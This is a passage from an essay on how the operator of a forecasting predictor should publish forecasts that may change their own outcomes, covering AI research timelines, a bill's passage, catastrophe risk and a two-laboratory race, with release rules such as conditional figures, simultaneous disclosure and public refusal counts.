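**Automated research.** In the earlier example, the removed answer was 2.5 years if nobody read the forecast. If publication attracted enough investment to raise the pace of research from 1.6 to 1.7 times normal, the four years of remaining work would take about 2.4 years. If publication instead had a 60% chance of causing a one-year pause, the average would be 3.1 years. The operator should therefore publish 2.4 to 3.1 years as the range produced by different reactions to the forecast, and give the ordinary uncertainty separately, since it is probably much larger. The operator shouldn't remove every tool that speeds up research, because the forecast would then describe a world without those tools.

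The bill had a 60% chance of passing if nobody saw a forecast, 20% if its supporters relaxed and 90% if they mobilised. The operator should publish all three figures as conditional forecasts, each with the level of campaigning it assumes, because a single range of 20% to 90% would be accurate but nearly useless. The conditional forecasts stay correct after publication as long as they affect the vote only through that campaigning. If opponents would also respond, each forecast must specify their response too. A developer that is only preparing for the law in private can still use the 60% figure.

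Publishing a probability for the catastrophe might lead to new rules or reassure developers, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate either effect. The operator also won't be able to check the forecast for years. The operator should therefore refuse to release a single unconditional probability as the predictor's answer, and instead publish the risk with and without a specific policy, such as 8% with new rules and 20% without them. Readers would still get the warning, so they would lose little without the single figure.

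The reason for this refusal is reliability. LawZero's rule might well allow the single figure, since publishing it could lower the risk. If an official insists on one number, the operator should give a rough estimate of the actual-world answer and present it as the operator's own judgement, not the predictor's. The operator can also give the removed answer, as long as it states the condition.

Under this procedure, the operator completely refuses a question such as "How far is laboratory A ahead of laboratory B?" when both laboratories will read the answer and the gap may be small. The operator should refuse before the predictor answers, so that the refusal doesn't reveal that the gap is small.

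### Rules for release

The operator should label every published number with what the predictor assumed about its own influence. When the operator can estimate both the removed answer and the actual-world answer, it should publish them side by side, as in "2.5 years if nobody reads this forecast, and 2.4 to 3.1 years now that we have published it". Readers can then see how much influence the operator thinks the forecast has, and object if they disagree. If the operator can estimate only one, it should say which is missing and why.

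The operator should normally tell all affected parties at the same time, on a date announced in advance, as statistical agencies do with employment figures. Otherwise the first reader can trade, lobby or change its research plans before anyone else knows. A fixed date also stops people from reading meaning into the timing.

In the two-team race with a small gap, disaster was least likely when only the leader heard the forecast, so equal access isn't always safest. To tell only the leader, the operator would need to know which team leads, trust it to use its advantage to improve safety, and keep the forecast secret from the rival, because a leak would raise the chance of disaster to 80%. A laboratory that runs its own predictor and leads the race would also benefit from concluding that only the leader should hear the forecast.

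Telling nobody is therefore the better default when publication looks dangerous. An operator who wants to tell only some of the parties should write down why, get approval from someone with no stake in the race, and publish the reason once that is safe.

The operator should also keep a public count of refusals by topic. If it has already computed an answer to a question it refuses, it should keep that answer sealed until the outcome is known. Outsiders could then check whether the operator had been hiding alarming forecasts or merely embarrassing ones. The sealed answers can't replace withheld rounds as a test of accuracy, because the operator didn't choose them at random.
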